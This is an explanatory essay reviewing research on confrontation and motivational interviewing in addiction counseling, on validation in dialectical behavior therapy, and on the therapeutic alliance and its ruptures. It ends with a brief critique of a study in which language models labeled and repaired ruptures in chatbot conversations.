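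Other reviews of motivational interviewing report mixed results. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites a meta-analysis of 119 studies that found a small advantage over alternative treatments (*d* = 0.22). But the US government's Prevention Services Clearinghouse, in *Motivational Interviewing*, lists 33 findings on young people's substance use from five studies, and none showed an effect in either direction.

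These results cannot show whether confrontation harms clients, because few of the comparison groups received it. But they weaken the old claim that gentle methods cannot help people with addictions. Frank's counselor can use a gentle method and get about the same result as with other treatments, without humiliating him.

### From the counselor's words to the client's drinking

Motivational interviewing is supposed to work because the counselor's skill leads clients to talk more about changing, and clients who talk this way then drink less. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each step with data from 36 studies and 3,025 participants.

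When counselors used more of the recommended skills, such as open questions and reflecting back what clients meant, clients produced more change talk (*r* = 0.55) but also more sustain talk (*r* = 0.40). This may be partly because longer sessions contain more of everything, so Magill and colleagues also looked at proportions. Sessions in which a larger share of the counselor's behavior fitted the method had a slightly higher share of change talk (*r* = 0.11).

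The second link is weak too. The amount of change talk was unrelated to later behavior. Clients with more sustain talk did worse (*r* = 0.19), and those with a higher share of change talk did somewhat better (*r* = 0.16). *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, from Goa, India, also linked better drinking outcomes to less sustain talk rather than more change talk. For Frank, dropping his arguments about work and Lent may therefore matter more than saying he wants to change.

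If a counselor's skill worked only through this chain, its correlation with a client's later behavior would be roughly 0.02, the product of the two links for proportions (0.11 × 0.16). The equivalent figure for the behaviors that the method discourages, including confrontation, warnings and unrequested advice, is about 0.03 (0.16 × 0.19). Both are much smaller than the 0.65 from 1993. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be going on in these sessions than the theory specifies.

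However, their data are poorly suited to judging harsh counseling. The counselors in these trials were well trained and closely monitored, so they rarely confronted anyone. Nearly all were also empathic, which may be why empathy did not predict outcomes. White and Miller describe an older study that randomly assigned problem drinkers to nine counselors whose empathy varied much more. All nine delivered the same behavior therapy, yet the share of clients who had not improved after six months ranged from none for the most empathic counselor to 75 percent for the least empathic. Less empathic counselors generally had worse results, but the exact figures are unreliable because, judging by the percentages, some counselors had only a few clients.

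### When clients welcome a warning

Confrontation can also mean a frank warning from someone the client trusts, such as a brother who has been sober for ten years. In 2010 Polcin and others studied residents of recovery houses, where people live together while staying off alcohol and drugs. They counted warnings about the possible harm from drinking or drug use as confrontation, and residents typically found these supportive, accurate and helpful. This does not establish that the warnings kept anyone sober, but it does show that "confrontation" covers very different experiences.

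A counselor's manner can affect how clients respond to confrontation. Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson (2005), in *How does motivational interviewing work?*, analyzed 103 substance abuse treatment sessions. Clients of counselors with better interpersonal skills were more involved, meaning that they cooperated, disclosed more and expressed more emotion. Surprisingly to the researchers, behaviors that motivational interviewing discourages strengthened this effect. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *How does motivational interviewing work?*, skilled counselors tended to avoid warnings and unrequested advice, but when they used them, their clients became more involved. One possible reason is that a counselor who is plainly worried seems more genuine if she admits it. Dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people with severe emotional difficulties, also pairs acceptance with demands.

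The study did not measure drinking, and its recordings may be unrepresentative. They came from a training trial, which Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) describe in *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*. The researchers asked clinicians to send in sessions that showed them at their best, so clinicians probably left out sessions in which a warning went badly. Counselors who want to use warnings also can't rely on their own judgment of their skill, because in the same trial, clinicians' ratings of their skill in motivational interviewing were unrelated to the skill they showed in recorded sessions.

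### Consent and control

Tom agreed to touch the doorknob, whereas the executive at the surprise meeting had no warning and risked losing his job. White and Miller describe how consent weakened as confrontation spread. Synanon's members had joined voluntarily, and those who were harsh to others could expect the same in return. In later programs, counselors confronted clients who could not answer back, and people sent by courts could not easily leave.

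Consent would not have been enough to make confrontation productive, because there is little reason to think that humiliation helps people stop drinking. Exposure frightens Tom because it has to bring him into contact with what he fears. But heavy drinkers can cut down after getting a letter that compares their drinking with other people's, as White and Miller note. Frank's memory of the night in March is painful, but his counselor doesn't need to make it more painful for it to affect him.

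Counselors who believed in the theory of denial also took away clients' control over treatment. If Frank complained that the sessions were making him drink more, they would take this as more denial and push harder. Exposure therapists face a milder version of this problem, since they regard Tom's urge to wash as part of his disorder and decline to answer some of his questions. But Tom agreed to those limits in advance, when he was calm, and nobody will stop him from washing.

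## Validation and pressure to change in dialectical behavior therapy

Confrontational counselors pushed clients to change and offered them very little acceptance. Therapists who practice dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) also push hard for change, but they try to show clients that their feelings make sense, which they call validation. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed DBT for people who were chronically suicidal. Many of them had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions and relationships, and impulsive acts such as self-injury.

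### Why neither pushing nor accepting was enough

In the late 1970s Linehan tried standard behavior therapy with suicidal women. She assumed that people who wanted to be dead lacked the skills to solve the problems that made them suffer, so therapy should teach those skills. Dimeff and Linehan (2008), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers*, report that many clients were extremely sensitive to criticism and felt that pressure to change dismissed everything they were going through. Some shut down, others stormed out, and a few attacked the therapist. When therapists dropped the pressure and encouraged clients to accept and tolerate their distress, clients thought the therapist was ignoring their suffering and became enraged or hopeless.

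In teaching slides on DBT, Barrett and Sansing (2019) note that therapists backed off when a client got angry or mentioned self-harm, and that the client then rewarded the change of topic with warmth. A therapist who judged her work by how warmly clients responded would gradually stop asking about suicide.

Linehan's solution was to combine the two approaches, and "dialectical" refers to this joining of opposites. The therapist accepts the client as she is and also insists that she change, often doing both within a few sentences.

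### What the treatment consists of

Nadia, an invented client, is 27, has borderline personality disorder, and hurts herself most weeks. In DBT she would have individual therapy, attend a skills group, and could phone her therapist for help between sessions. Her therapist would meet regularly with a team, because this work wears therapists down.

The skills group teaches mindfulness, distress tolerance, emotion regulation and interpersonal effectiveness, according to *Towards optimal treatment selection for borderline personality disorder patients (BOOTS)*. The first two are mainly about acceptance. Mindfulness is noticing what is happening without judging it, and distress tolerance is getting through a crisis without making it worse. The other two are about change, such as calming an emotion or asking a friend for something without a fight.

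Nadia and her therapist follow a fixed order of priorities. They first address behavior that threatens her life, then behavior that disrupts therapy, such as missing sessions or arriving drunk, and then problems like homelessness or domestic violence. If Nadia hurt herself on Tuesday and wants to spend Thursday's session on her landlord, they discuss the self-harm first.

They do this with a chain analysis, a step-by-step reconstruction of a crisis. On Tuesday Nadia had slept three hours. Her friend Jo canceled dinner by text, and Nadia thought, "She's had enough of me." She felt unbearably ashamed and hurt herself. The shame faded within minutes, and later Jo called to apologize. The relief and Jo's kindness afterward help explain why Nadia might hurt herself again.

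Something different could happen at each link. Nadia could use a distress tolerance skill when the shame starts. She could practice exposure by rereading Jo's text in the session and letting the shame rise and fall without escaping it. The therapist can also change the contingencies, meaning what follows each behavior. For example, she can talk with Nadia at length when Nadia calls before hurting herself, so that asking for help gets more attention than an injury does.

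Going back over Tuesday is unpleasant, and it counts as productive discomfort only if Nadia has agreed to work this way.

### Six levels of validation

Linehan divided validation into six levels. The examples show what Nadia's therapist might do or say.

| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays close attention | Puts down her notes and asks what Nadia did when the text arrived |
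| 2 | Reflects back what the client said | "You read it and thought she was finished with you. Have I got that right?" |
| 3 | Puts into words what the client has not said | "I wonder if you were ashamed as well as angry." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by the client's history or biology | "Your mother used to stop speaking to you for days, so a canceled plan scares you." |
| 5 | Shows that the reaction makes sense in the present situation | "She canceled an hour before dinner. Most people would be hurt." |
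| 6 | Responds as one person to another, without a professional manner | "I was really worried when I heard your message." |

*Six Levels of Validation*, a public handout, notes that validation is not approval. Nadia's therapist can say that the hurt was reasonable without saying that the injury was reasonable. She should not agree that Jo has had enough of Nadia, because there is no sign that this is true.

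### One exchange

"You're going to make me go through Tuesday again," Nadia says. "It worked, okay? Nothing else works."

"It did work," says the therapist. "You were so ashamed you wanted to disappear, and ten minutes later you weren't. I can see why you'd hate to give that up." Nadia looks up. "That also worries me, because Jo will cancel again some day, and you'll do the same thing. I want you to have another option by then. When could you have called me?"

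Nadia says she would only have been bothering her. The therapist asks whether she thought that before or after reading Jo's text. "Before," Nadia says, irritated. "Since I woke up. Can we talk about my landlord?" "Yes, at half past. I'd like to hear about the morning first."

Nadia might have gone home feeling understood but without a plan for the next canceled dinner if the therapist had stopped after her first reply. If the therapist had started with her own worry, Nadia would probably have taken it to mean that she had failed again. The therapist also declined to change the subject, though doing so would have made the next ten minutes easier for both of them.

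### Trials on suicide attempts and self-injury

By 2008, researchers at five institutions had published nine randomized trials of DBT. In the first, published in 1991, Linehan and others compared DBT with usual treatment for chronically suicidal people with borderline personality disorder. DBT saved about $9,000 per client in the treatment year. But a new therapy with specially trained therapists can outperform usual treatment for reasons unrelated to its methods. In their 2006 trial, Linehan and others therefore set a harder test by comparing a year of DBT with a year of therapy by experts. They then followed clients for another year.

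Dimeff and Linehan count both trials as evidence that DBT reduces suicide attempts and self-injury. Linehan has a stake in that conclusion, but they also cite a Dutch trial.

A later trial compared DBT with individual and group supportive therapy in adolescents who had attempted suicide. MDedge reports that there were 173 participants, and Healio (2018) reports that DBT reduced both suicide attempts and self-harm more than supportive therapy did. This result is more relevant to the question of acceptance and change than a comparison with usual treatment, because supportive therapists offer plenty of warmth. However, DBT differs from supportive therapy in many ways besides the pressure to change.

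DBT also kept more clients than usual treatment in *Dialectical behavior therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder and drug-dependence* (1999), a trial with 28 women. Dimeff and Linehan give retention as 64 percent in DBT and 27 percent in usual treatment. Those percentages do not fit the group sizes of 12 and 16, but they match 7 of 11 women and 4 of 15, so the calculation probably left out one woman from each group. The difference is large either way, but DBT was worse at keeping clients when it was compared with a therapy built on validation.

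### The 2002 comparison with validation alone

In *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12 step*, Linehan and others randomly assigned 23 women with borderline personality disorder and heroin dependence to one of the two treatments for a year. All of them took a replacement opioid and gave urine samples three times a week.

Twelve women received comprehensive validation therapy. Their therapists used DBT's main acceptance strategies in a warm, supportive atmosphere and, according to Psychiatric Times, did not directly emphasize changing behavior. The women also had to attend at least one Narcotics Anonymous meeting a week at the clinic. The two therapists, who were also members, led these meetings.

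The other eleven had DBT adapted for drug use, in which the therapist asks for abstinence in the first session. The client commits to stopping at once for as long as she is sure she can manage, even if only five minutes, and then renews the commitment. If she uses drugs again, the therapist helps her, without blame, to work out what led to the lapse, repair any harm it did, and return to the goal of total abstinence. Dimeff and Linehan call this "failing well".

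| | Validation and 12-step | DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 12 | 11 |
| Stayed in treatment all year | 12 (100%) | 7 (64%) |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Rose significantly | Stayed down |
| Opiate-positive urine tests four months after treatment | 33% | 27% |
| Accuracy of women's own reports of opiate use | Lower | Higher |

In both groups, opiate use fell from its initial level and the women's mental health improved. Attendance favored validation, while urine tests in the last third of the year favored DBT. Results four months after the year ended gave little reason to prefer either treatment.

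The difference in retention reflects four dropouts, all women in the DBT group. If the type of treatment had no effect on dropout, all four would be in the DBT group about 4 percent of the time, and all four would be in the same group, whichever it was, about 9 percent of the time. With so few people, the data are compatible with true retention rates of 31 to 89 percent for DBT and 74 to 100 percent for validation therapy. It is reasonable to suspect that validation keeps more clients in treatment, but the size of the difference is unknown.

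The late difference in opiate use is harder to interpret. If the four women who left DBT also stopped giving samples, the DBT results for those months came only from the seven who stayed, while the validation results included everyone. Women who stay may well be doing better than those who leave. It is also possible that validation was still helping some women who would have quit a more demanding treatment.

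Even if both differences are real, the trial does not show that validation or pressure caused them. The validation group also had meetings led by their own therapists, which may have kept them in treatment. The DBT group learned skills that the others did not, and those skills might have protected them late in the year without any pressure from a therapist.

Women in the validation group reported their opiate use less accurately, a finding that has received less attention but matters for anyone who relies on questionnaires. If they mostly underreported, their accounts would have hidden some of the late rise in use that the urine tests picked up. Perhaps they did not want to disappoint therapists they liked, or perhaps DBT's matter-of-fact response to lapses made it easier for women in that group to admit them.

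A later University of Washington trial registration, *Evaluation of Dialectical Behavior Therapy (DBT)*, sets a target of 86 people, also with borderline personality disorder and opiate addiction. But the trial compares DBT with standard drug counseling, so it can't explain what happened in 2002. *WADD-SEPD Consensus on Psychological Treatment of Dual Disorders II* favors DBT for people with both borderline personality disorder and drug problems, while noting that only a few studies support this.

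### Is the balance the active ingredient?

Linehan's theory is that acceptance and change work better together than either does alone. A direct test would randomly assign clients to acceptance, to change or to both, with equal hours of treatment. The 2002 trial compared something like acceptance alone with a combination of acceptance and change. The claim that change alone fails comes mainly from her early clinical experience.

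Researchers have tested DBT by removing parts of it. Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk*, randomly assigned 99 women to standard DBT, to skills training with a case manager, or to DBT individual therapy with an activities group in place of skills training. Treatment lasted a year, with another year of follow-up. HealthDay's *Dialectical Behavior Tx Aids Borderline Personality Disorder* (2015) reports that the versions with skills training were the most effective, but the advantage was in measures other than suicide-related outcomes, which were similar in all three groups.

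All three groups may have received what mattered most for preventing suicide. Linehan says in Psychiatric News' *Various DBT Interventions Reduce Suicide Risk* that every therapist had the DBT protocol for assessing and managing suicide risk as a precaution, which may have evened out the results. Each group also received some mixture of acceptance and change, because the skills themselves include both. The trial is therefore useful evidence about skills training but not a test of the balance between acceptance and change.

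In a much smaller, earlier trial, eleven suicidal clients who were already seeing a therapist outside DBT added the DBT skills group, and eight waited for it. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Dimeff and Linehan conclude that separate pieces of DBT do not improve results for such clients. But with 19 people, the trial could easily have missed a benefit, and the 2015 results suggest that skills training can help when the rest of the care is organized around it.

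They also report that clients in the 2002 trial had more drug-free urine tests if their therapists followed the DBT manual closely. That comparison involves groups of three and four, and the manual may be easier to follow with clients who are doing well.

Validation is not unique to DBT either. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* notes that psychodynamic therapists also consider empathy and validation central to treating borderline personality disorder. When DBT outperforms such a therapy, validation alone is unlikely to be the reason.

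### When to validate and when to push

Within-session studies suggest that validation has a short-term effect on clients' emotions. Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019), in *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, followed 52 clients from their third to their seventh session. Clients finished a session with less negative emotion when they felt more validated than was usual for them, and with more when they felt more invalidated than usual. The link with validation was stronger in clients with more features of borderline personality disorder. But clients rated both the therapist and their own mood, so a client who was already feeling better might have judged the therapist more kindly.

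Researchers avoided this problem by counting what therapists did in 121 DBT sessions with 35 clients. The total amount of validation was unrelated to changes in clients' emotions. More use of the lower levels went with less positive emotion. Clients' moods were better when therapists used more of the higher levels, except for Level 4, which went with worse moods. Nadia may not enjoy hearing that her fear of a canceled dinner goes back to her mother, even if it is true and helps her later. Here too, it is unclear what caused what, because a therapist may fall back on nodding and paraphrasing when a client is already upset.

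Feeling validated may also help clients stay in therapy. In a study of 50 clients at clinics where trainees practiced cognitive behavioral therapy, those who felt more validated in early sessions were less likely to drop out, even after the researchers accounted for symptom severity. The trainees' own ratings of how validating they had been did not predict dropout.

None of these studies tested whether validation at a particular moment makes the next push for change more effective, which therapists need to know. *The who and what of validation* proposes that validation lowers the intensity of negative emotion, and that a calmer client can then learn and use new skills. It also notes that researchers have rarely investigated how or why validation works.

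The timing therefore remains a matter of clinical theory. Nadia's therapist uses DBT's order of priorities to decide what to push on, and Nadia's reactions to judge how hard to push. If Nadia goes silent or picks up her coat, the therapist returns to what was reasonable about her reaction until Nadia can listen again, and then asks about Tuesday morning.

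## The therapeutic alliance, its ruptures and the direction of cause

Nadia and her therapist build a therapeutic alliance when the therapist shows that she understands Nadia and they agree on what to work on. Clients who rate the alliance highly tend to recover more. The alliance may help them recover, but clients may also think better of a therapist because they are already recovering.

### How closely alliance and outcome are linked

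The link between alliance and outcome is modest but very consistent. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 independent samples, totaling about 30,000 clients, and found an average correlation of 0.278, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in outcome. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of clients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 percent of other clients. A clinic that used alliance scores to predict who would have an above-average outcome would therefore be wrong about four clients in ten.

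Only 2 percent of the correlations were negative. The link was about as strong in 23 samples of people treated remotely, mostly over the internet (*r* = 0.275). It was weaker for substance use (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15) than for most other conditions, including PTSD (0.31), though the PTSD figure comes from only seven samples. Researchers used 39 different alliance questionnaires, and the best-known ones share less than half their variance, so "alliance" did not mean quite the same thing in every study.

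The timing of the rating also affects the correlation. Ratings from the first five sessions had an average correlation of 0.22 with outcome, accounting for about 5 percent of the variance, while ratings from the end of treatment had a correlation of 0.30. A client who rates the alliance in her last week already knows how therapy has turned out, so the lower figure is the better guide to how well an early rating predicts outcome.

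### How recovery can raise the alliance score

A correlation like this would also appear if the alliance had no effect. The eight invented clients below all start with a PHQ-9 score of 18. They rate the alliance after session three on a questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. By then, four have improved by six points on the PHQ-9, and their relief adds ten points to their alliance ratings.

| Client | PHQ-9 at session 3 | Alliance at session 3 | PHQ-9 at the end | Total improvement |
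|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 55 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 65 | 18 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 65 | 8 | 10 |
| E | 12 | 65 | 12 | 6 |
| F | 12 | 65 | 2 | 16 |
| G | 12 | 75 | 12 | 6 |
| H | 12 | 75 | 2 | 16 |

Clients who rated the alliance at 55 improved by 5 points on average, those at 65 by 8, and those at 75 by 11. The correlation is 0.36, higher than in most real studies, even though the alliance had no effect on these clients' improvement. After session three, one client in each pair improved by ten points and the other did not improve at all, whatever their alliance score. The correlation comes entirely from early improvement, which raised both the alliance rating and total improvement.

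Other factors could also produce a correlation between alliance and outcome. A client who trusts people easily may warm to her therapist and also have friends who help her recover. A skilled therapist may be both likable and good at planning exposure exercises. And because clients often rate both the alliance and their own symptoms, an optimistic client may report a strong alliance and mild symptoms.

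The 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues provides some evidence against these explanations. The correlation was only slightly lower when outside observers rated the alliance (0.22) than when clients did (0.25), so a client's tendency to rate things favorably on both forms cannot explain most of it. In 66 studies, researchers reported the correlation with and without adjusting for factors such as initial severity or early improvement. It averaged 0.25 unadjusted and 0.22 adjusted, a difference that chance could explain. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and they can easily overlook a trait like trust.

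### Testing which change comes first

Researchers can test the direction of cause by recording how much a client has improved before she rates the alliance, then checking whether the rating still predicts later changes in symptoms. Falkenström and colleagues (2013) did this with a large set of primary care therapy records in *Working alliance predicts psychotherapy outcome even while controlling for prior symptom improvement*. Early improvement predicted the alliance rating at session three, as in the table. Unlike in the table, the rating also predicted how quickly symptoms changed from then until the end of therapy, even after the researchers accounted for the earlier improvement.

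This approach still compares different people, so a trusting client could have both a better alliance and a faster recovery. Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for within-patient effects, as Hoeboer did with distress during exposure. Suppose Ruth usually rates the alliance at about 70 but gives session five a 75. They would then check whether her symptoms are lower than expected when she arrives for session six. A simple version of the model is

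next symptoms = *a* + *b* × current symptoms + *c* × (current alliance − usual alliance)

The second term accounts for how Ruth is already doing. If *c* is −0.1, a rating five points above her usual goes with a symptom score at the next session that is half a point lower than the model would otherwise predict. Ruth is about as trusting in week six as in week five, so her trust cannot easily explain the difference. The model is also lagged, with the alliance rating coming before the symptom score it predicts, so next week's symptoms cannot have influenced this week's rating.

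*The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) applied models of this kind to sessions one to seven, using data on 5,350 participants from 17 studies in nine countries. It found effects in both directions. After a session with a better alliance than usual, clients tended to have fewer symptoms at the next one. When clients arrived with fewer symptoms than usual, they tended to rate the alliance higher afterwards. The link from alliance to later symptoms was stronger in clients who generally rated the alliance highly or had milder symptoms. The researchers describe an upward spiral, in which a good session brings some relief and the relief improves the next session.

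This is much better evidence than a simple correlation. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analyzed every dataset in the same way, and 19 of the 22 teams they contacted agreed to contribute. But clients usually reported symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it, so the effect of symptoms on the alliance was measured after about an hour, while the effect of the alliance on symptoms had to last until the next session to be detected. Comparing the sizes of the two effects therefore cannot show which is more important.

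A stricter analysis of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression gave a weaker result. *Reevaluating the Alliance–Outcome Relationship in the Early Sessions of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* combined two studies with 191 patients. In the main model, alliance predicted later symptoms and symptoms predicted later alliance. Neither link was significant after the researchers removed each patient's overall trend over time (detrending).

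Detrending matters because alliance ratings often rise over the first weeks of therapy while symptoms fall. Two measures that move steadily in opposite directions will be correlated even if neither affects the other. If Ruth's alliance rating rises by two points every week and her symptoms fall by one, the detrended model ignores both changes. It tests only whether alliance ratings above her own trend come before symptoms below her trend. But if a good alliance produces steady improvement, detrending removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. The reanalysis concludes that the alliance plays at most a small role in this treatment. That is reasonable, though 191 patients may be too few to detect a small effect after detrending.

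### When therapists rate the alliance

Therapists' ratings are weaker evidence. *Therapist-Reported Alliance* (Zilcha-Mano, Solomonov and colleagues, 2015) studied 149 patients in a depression trial. About a third had psychotherapy, and the rest had short supportive meetings plus either an antidepressant or a placebo. Patients and those treating them rated the alliance from 1 to 7 in weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Patients' ratings averaged 5.46 and therapists' 4.98, and the two sets were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.28).

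When a therapist rated the alliance higher than usual for a patient, that patient tended to be less depressed at the time. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms. Therapists may feel they get along better with patients who are improving.

The analysis also found, surprisingly, that when therapists rated the alliance lower than usual for a patient, the patient tended to be less depressed several sessions later. On one depression questionnaire, a rating one point lower went with a score about four points better. Perhaps some therapists noticed a problem and dealt with it, which would fit the idea that difficult periods can be useful.

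But the method could produce this result by arithmetic alone. The researchers compared each rating with the patient's own average, and some patients had only two measurements. Suppose a therapist rates the alliance 4 and later 6, while the patient's depression eases. The average is 5, so the first rating is one point below it and the second is one point above. The model then links a weak early alliance to later improvement, although alliance and mood simply improved together. The distortion is smaller with three or four ratings, but it remains.

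### Why lagged models are not proof

A lagged model with within-patient data rules out stable traits and next week's symptoms as explanations for this week's rating, but not other things that change during treatment. If a patient starts sleeping better because a noisy neighbor has moved out, she may enjoy her next session more and be less anxious the following week. Her higher alliance rating would come before the fall in her symptoms without causing it.

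The questionnaires also obscure the order of events. Because the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover the previous two weeks, the score Ruth gives before session six also reflects the week before session five. An improvement that began before session five might not show up fully until the later score, making it look as though the alliance came first.

Random assignment could test whether the alliance causes improvement, but Flückiger and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically assign clients to a bad alliance. They still call the alliance a moderate causal factor, based on studies that measure it before the outcome. "Causal" is too strong for that kind of evidence. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning therapists to training in building the alliance, but the training might also improve their other skills.

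A good alliance could also help mainly by keeping clients in treatment. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* describes a study in which clients with a stronger early alliance were more likely to complete individual therapy, but did not have better results for depression or anxiety. In group therapy, the alliance made no difference to whether clients stayed. If the alliance usually works this way, it helps by keeping clients in a demanding treatment long enough for the treatment to work.

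### Ruptures

A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) describes three forms: disagreement about goals, a lack of cooperation on tasks, and a strained emotional bond. Clients show ruptures either by confronting the therapist or by withdrawing, which is quieter and easy to miss.

Marcus, the veteran whose friend died in a convoy, is in his fifth session of prolonged exposure. He might recount the explosion in two minutes in a flat voice and, when his therapist asks how it was, say, "Fine. Whatever you think we should do." This would be withdrawal, even though he did what she asked and agreed with her. He might instead turn to confrontation, stopping halfway through to say, "You've never been in a convoy. I feel worse every week and you just write numbers down."

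The Rupture Resolution Rating System, a manual for observers who code recordings of therapy, lists signs of two kinds of rupture, withdrawal and confrontation. Signs of withdrawal include very short answers, abstract talk, long stories that avoid the subject, laughing while describing something painful, excessive deference, and harsh self-criticism. Signs of confrontation include complaining about the therapist or the treatment, refusing an exercise, defending oneself, and trying to control the therapist.

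Researchers can also look for a sudden drop in a client's alliance scores, or ask clients and therapists whether there was any tension. But if Marcus and his therapist argue and make up within the same session, the score he gives at the end may be normal. A client who defers to his therapist in the room may do the same on the form. Therapists' reports have a weakness too, since their ratings matched their patients' only loosely in the depression trial. Observers can catch more, but they have to guess whether a one-word answer is a sign of trouble or just how the client talks.

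### Repairing a rupture in prolonged exposure

Suppose Marcus has made his complaint about the numbers. His therapist puts down her pen. "You've been telling me it's getting worse, and I've carried on as if you hadn't," she says. "What are the days after a session like?" He says he doesn't sleep on Thursdays, and he has begun to wonder whether she has a plan or is just waiting for him to break. She says she should have explained it better, and explains again why they keep returning to the memory. Then she asks what he would need to continue. They agree that she will stop writing while he talks, and that next week he will start with the part of the story he finds hardest, so that he doesn't spend forty minutes dreading it.

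She has invited him to talk about his feelings, admitted her part in the problem, explained the reason for the exercise and changed how they do it. All four are among the manual's ten strategies for repair. Marcus still has to recount the explosion, but he has agreed to it again with a better idea of why, so his distress next Thursday is more likely to count as productive discomfort.

The therapist could have mishandled the repair in two opposite ways. She could have treated the complaint as more avoidance of the memory, which would have repeated the mistake of the addiction counselors who took every objection as denial. Or she could have offered to spend a few weeks talking about Marcus's sister instead. He would probably have felt better at once and rated the session highly, but the exposure would have stopped.

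Timing seems to matter as well. Clinicians surveyed by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) generally thought it less effective to point out a client's patterns, or push for other changes, during a rupture, though they expected these steps to be useful in later sessions. Marcus's therapist may have noticed that he also accuses his sister of not listening, but this would be a bad moment to mention it. The survey collected clinicians' opinions about what works and did not measure client outcomes.

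Clients can have a good alliance with their therapist during distressing treatment. The 2018 meta-analysis includes a study of 116 people who had prolonged exposure for PTSD, in which a better alliance went with better results (*r* = 0.38). *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients* followed 39 young people and found that symptoms fell more during therapy in those who rated the alliance higher. As in the rest of the research, the direction of cause is uncertain in both studies, and neither shows what repairing a rupture achieves.

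An average alliance score can hide a rupture. If Marcus rates his first six sessions 75, 76, 74, 58, 67 and 76, his average is 71. A client who gives a 71 every week has the same average but no drop like the one in Marcus's fourth session.

### Does repair predict a better outcome?

To study whether repairing a rupture is linked to better outcomes, researchers have compared clients whose alliance recovered with clients whose alliance did not. In *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, Muran, Eubanks and Samstag (2022) look back on three decades of their own work on ruptures, but still few studies have linked repair to outcome. Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter found a correlation of 0.24 between repair episodes and outcome in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, an earlier article with the same title as the 2019 chapter. According to *Open Door Review III*, that analysis covered three studies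 with 148 patients. With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.39.

The 2019 chapter has a larger analysis of 11 studies and 1,314 patients, which compared patients with repaired ruptures to those with unrepaired ones. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that successful repair goes with better outcomes and less dropout. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the "intriguing possibility" that a repaired rupture helps clients more than never having had one.

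This is plausible. Someone who gives 83 out of 84 every week may have an excellent relationship with her therapist. She may also be too polite to complain, or the two of them may have settled into pleasant conversations that never touch her problem, like the truce between prison staff and inmates that Bordin described. Marcus's 58 shows that he will give a low score when he is unhappy, so his later 76 is easier to believe than a 76 from someone who has never given any other score. He may also have learned that he can be angry with someone who is trying to help him without losing her, which could help him a good deal because he keeps fighting with his sister.

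Comparing repaired with unrepaired ruptures cannot show whether a dip in alliance scores followed by recovery is better than a steady high score. Researchers would also need a group without ruptures, and they would have to separate clients with a strong alliance from those who circle the top score out of habit, which is difficult when scores are inflated.

Even the simpler claim that repair is better than no repair is hard to establish. If Marcus drops out after giving a 58, he can't give a higher score later, so he might count as both an unrepaired rupture and a treatment failure, when his leaving explains both. Clients who stay longer also have more time to have a rupture and get over it. And Marcus might rate session six higher simply because he has started sleeping, so the direction of cause is again unclear.

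Some dips in scores may not be ruptures. Marcus could give a low score because he had a headache or misread the form, and his next score would probably be closer to normal whatever his therapist did. A researcher who looks only at scores could record the rise as a successful repair. Observers who watch the session can avoid that mistake, but they cannot tell how the client would have done if the therapist had ignored the problem.

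The evidence is good enough to justify looking into a sudden drop in the alliance instead of hoping it will pass. Flückiger and colleagues recommend that therapists address ruptures directly and immediately, which has little downside even if the benefit turns out to be small. But it is too early to treat a dip and recovery as a sign of better therapy, and a therapist who believed that might provoke conflicts in order to resolve them.

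### How language models handle ruptures

An AI counselor would also have to notice when a client is pulling away or objecting, and respond in a way that keeps the work going. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a mental health chatbot, based on the manual for rating ruptures and each containing at least one rupture. Twenty-two mental health professionals and trainees each read seven conversations and chose a broad category of rupture, then a specific sign. Three language models did the same for all 21. Each model also chose one of the manual's ten repair strategies and wrote the chatbot's next reply, which the professionals rated from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

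| | Professionals | ChatGPT 5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the broad category (of 6) | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched the specific sign (of 14) | 56% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Average rating of repair replies | not rated | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.95 |

The models did not necessarily understand the clients better than the professionals did, because the right answers were the labels from which the researchers had written the conversations. A clinician on their team had checked the scenarios. In one conversation, the label was defensiveness, a form of confrontation. All three models chose the broad category that matched the label, but all seven professionals who read the conversation independently chose minimal response, a form of withdrawal. Given their agreement, the label may be wrong.

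Professionals who already knew the manual's concepts matched the broad categories 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the others. Years of clinical experience made no clear difference. This suggests the task partly measured how well people knew the manual. The professionals also said they missed hearing the tone of voice and seeing facial expressions. One said that short answers would not be a rupture if the client always talked that way.

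The test was also easier than real therapy because every conversation contained a rupture, so it could not measure how often a model would wrongly detect one. Such errors matter because a chatbot that asked about tension after every brief answer would soon create tension.

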